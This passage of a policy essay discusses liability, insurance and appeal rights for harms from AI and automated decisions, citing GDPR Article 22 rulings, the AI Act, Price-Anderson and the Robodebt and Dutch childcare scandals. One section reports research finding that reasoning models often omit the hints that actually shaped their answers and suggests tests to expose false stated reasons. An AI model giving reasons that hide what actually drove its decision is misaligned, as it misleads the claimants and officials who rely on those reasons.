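Suppose a small company has assets of $50 million and a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year would remove the risk. The safeguard is worthwhile for society, because the expected harm is $20 million a year. But the company can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. The largest AI companies have far more assets, but some of the disasters they worry about would also cost far more.

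The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. Victims would not have to prove negligence using evidence held by the laboratory. Strict liability wouldn't change the calculation above, which already assumes that the company always loses in court. In a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that existing law falls short for very large harms but thinks a reformed version could do better. Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a company pays while it still has money. The idea is good, but a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen.

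### Insurance, exclusions and a state backstop

Compulsory insurance can correct part of this problem. If the small company had to carry $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $10 million a year without the safeguard and almost nothing with it, so spending $5 million on the safeguard would save money. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard exists and if the company is legally liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause.

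In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A hospital could renew its policy and find out only after an accident that its AI tool wasn't covered. Malpractice insurance has a different gap, because it normally covers negligence by clinicians, and there may be no negligent clinician if an AI system prescribes by itself. Doctronic says it has bought malpractice cover for its AI, which suggests that insurers will cover AI for a narrow task with a defined list of drugs.

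A general model is much harder to insure, because one fault could produce claims from every hospital at once and insurers have little claims history for calculating a premium.

Nuclear power had similar problems in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners pay for accidents in layers. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every owner contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The owners' liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about further losses. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, so the shared layer has never been needed.

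The shared layer is the most attractive part for AI, because laboratories that had to pay for each other's accidents would have a reason to monitor each other. But the cost would be split among only a handful of leading laboratories, compared with 94 American reactors. To raise $15 billion, five laboratories would each have to promise $3 billion, and a disaster that bankrupted one could weaken the others too.

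The cap on liability is much less attractive. It makes the risk insurable, but it also makes the public pay for the worst accidents while the owners keep the profits. The EU couldn't simply copy it, since the Product Liability Directive forbids national limits on what a manufacturer owes an injured person. A better version would cap the compulsory insurance instead of the liability. Above that cap, the state would pay victims promptly and then recover what it could from the company. The Directive allows schemes to compensate victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money, so a levy on providers could fund the European version.

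### Notice, reasons and human review

People who are refused a loan or lose a benefit can't rely on product liability, so they need rights against the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly agrees. In contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

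The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder to avoid Article 22 by arguing that a decision wasn't "solely" automated. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, a lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 may therefore apply to an AI supplier even when an official makes the final decision.

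In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. If a company claims its method is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must see the information and decide how much the customer gets.

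In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that companies could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left Article 22 unchanged. Britain has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions as long as people are told about the decision and can get a human to review it, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. This approach is defensible for quick, reversible decisions, but it puts a heavy burden on claimants who don't know they can object or are too ill to do so.

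Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when a decision isn't fully automated. If a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision with serious effects on someone, that person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right will probably have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, when deployers will also have to tell people that they are using such a system. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a benefits claimant will have it but the warfarin patient won't, because her tool is high-risk as a medical device. There is no good reason for that difference, and a legislature could extend the right to every critical decision.

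### Whether a general model's reasons count

A general model can write a polite, specific refusal letter in seconds, but the letter may not give the real reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may do better, but an agency can't assume that they do.

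Such a letter wouldn't by itself meet the Dun & Bradstreet standard, which requires the principles actually applied, but the agency could test the stated reason. Suppose the stated reason is that a claimant earned €80 too much. The agency lowers the earnings in the file by €100 and runs the case 20 times. If the system still refuses the claim in most runs, the stated reason didn't decide the case. The agency can also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's name, and check that the result stays the same. These tests can expose a false reason, but they can't prove that a reason is complete, because several facts may have jointly led to the refusal.

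For benefits with clear rules, it is safer to have the model only read the payslips and have an ordinary program apply the earnings limit. The letter can then state both the rule and the figures, such as "earnings in March: €2,100", so a claimant who earned €1,200 can spot the error immediately. This doesn't work for judging whether someone tried hard enough to find a job. An official should make that decision and write the reasons, and must be prepared to defend them.

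### What Robodebt cost

Giving people reasons for a decision is of little use if nobody has to act on a successful appeal. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Many had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove debts that the government had never properly established.

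These people had a right to appeal, and some won. In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaged income couldn't by itself establish a debt. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department refunded that one person and kept using the method on everyone else, without appealing the ruling. The government didn't concede the point in the Federal Court until November 2019. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts, and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and another A$475 million in 2025.

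The Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small errors, and falsely treated many of them as fraudsters. The country's highest administrative court accepted these all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, so parents who appealed on that ground usually lost. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

AI would make both failures easier to repeat, since one fault can affect thousands of people and most of them won't appeal. If a system wrongly refuses 10,000 claims and 5% of the claimants appeal successfully, 9,500 people still don't get what they are owed. The law should therefore require the agency to prove its case, keep existing payments going during an appeal, and publish rulings with the names removed. When a tribunal finds a fault that could affect other people, the agency should have to stop similar decisions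 within days, find everyone affected, and correct their cases without waiting for them to ask. The tribunal also needs to be able to reject a rule that is grossly disproportionate, even if the system applied it correctly.
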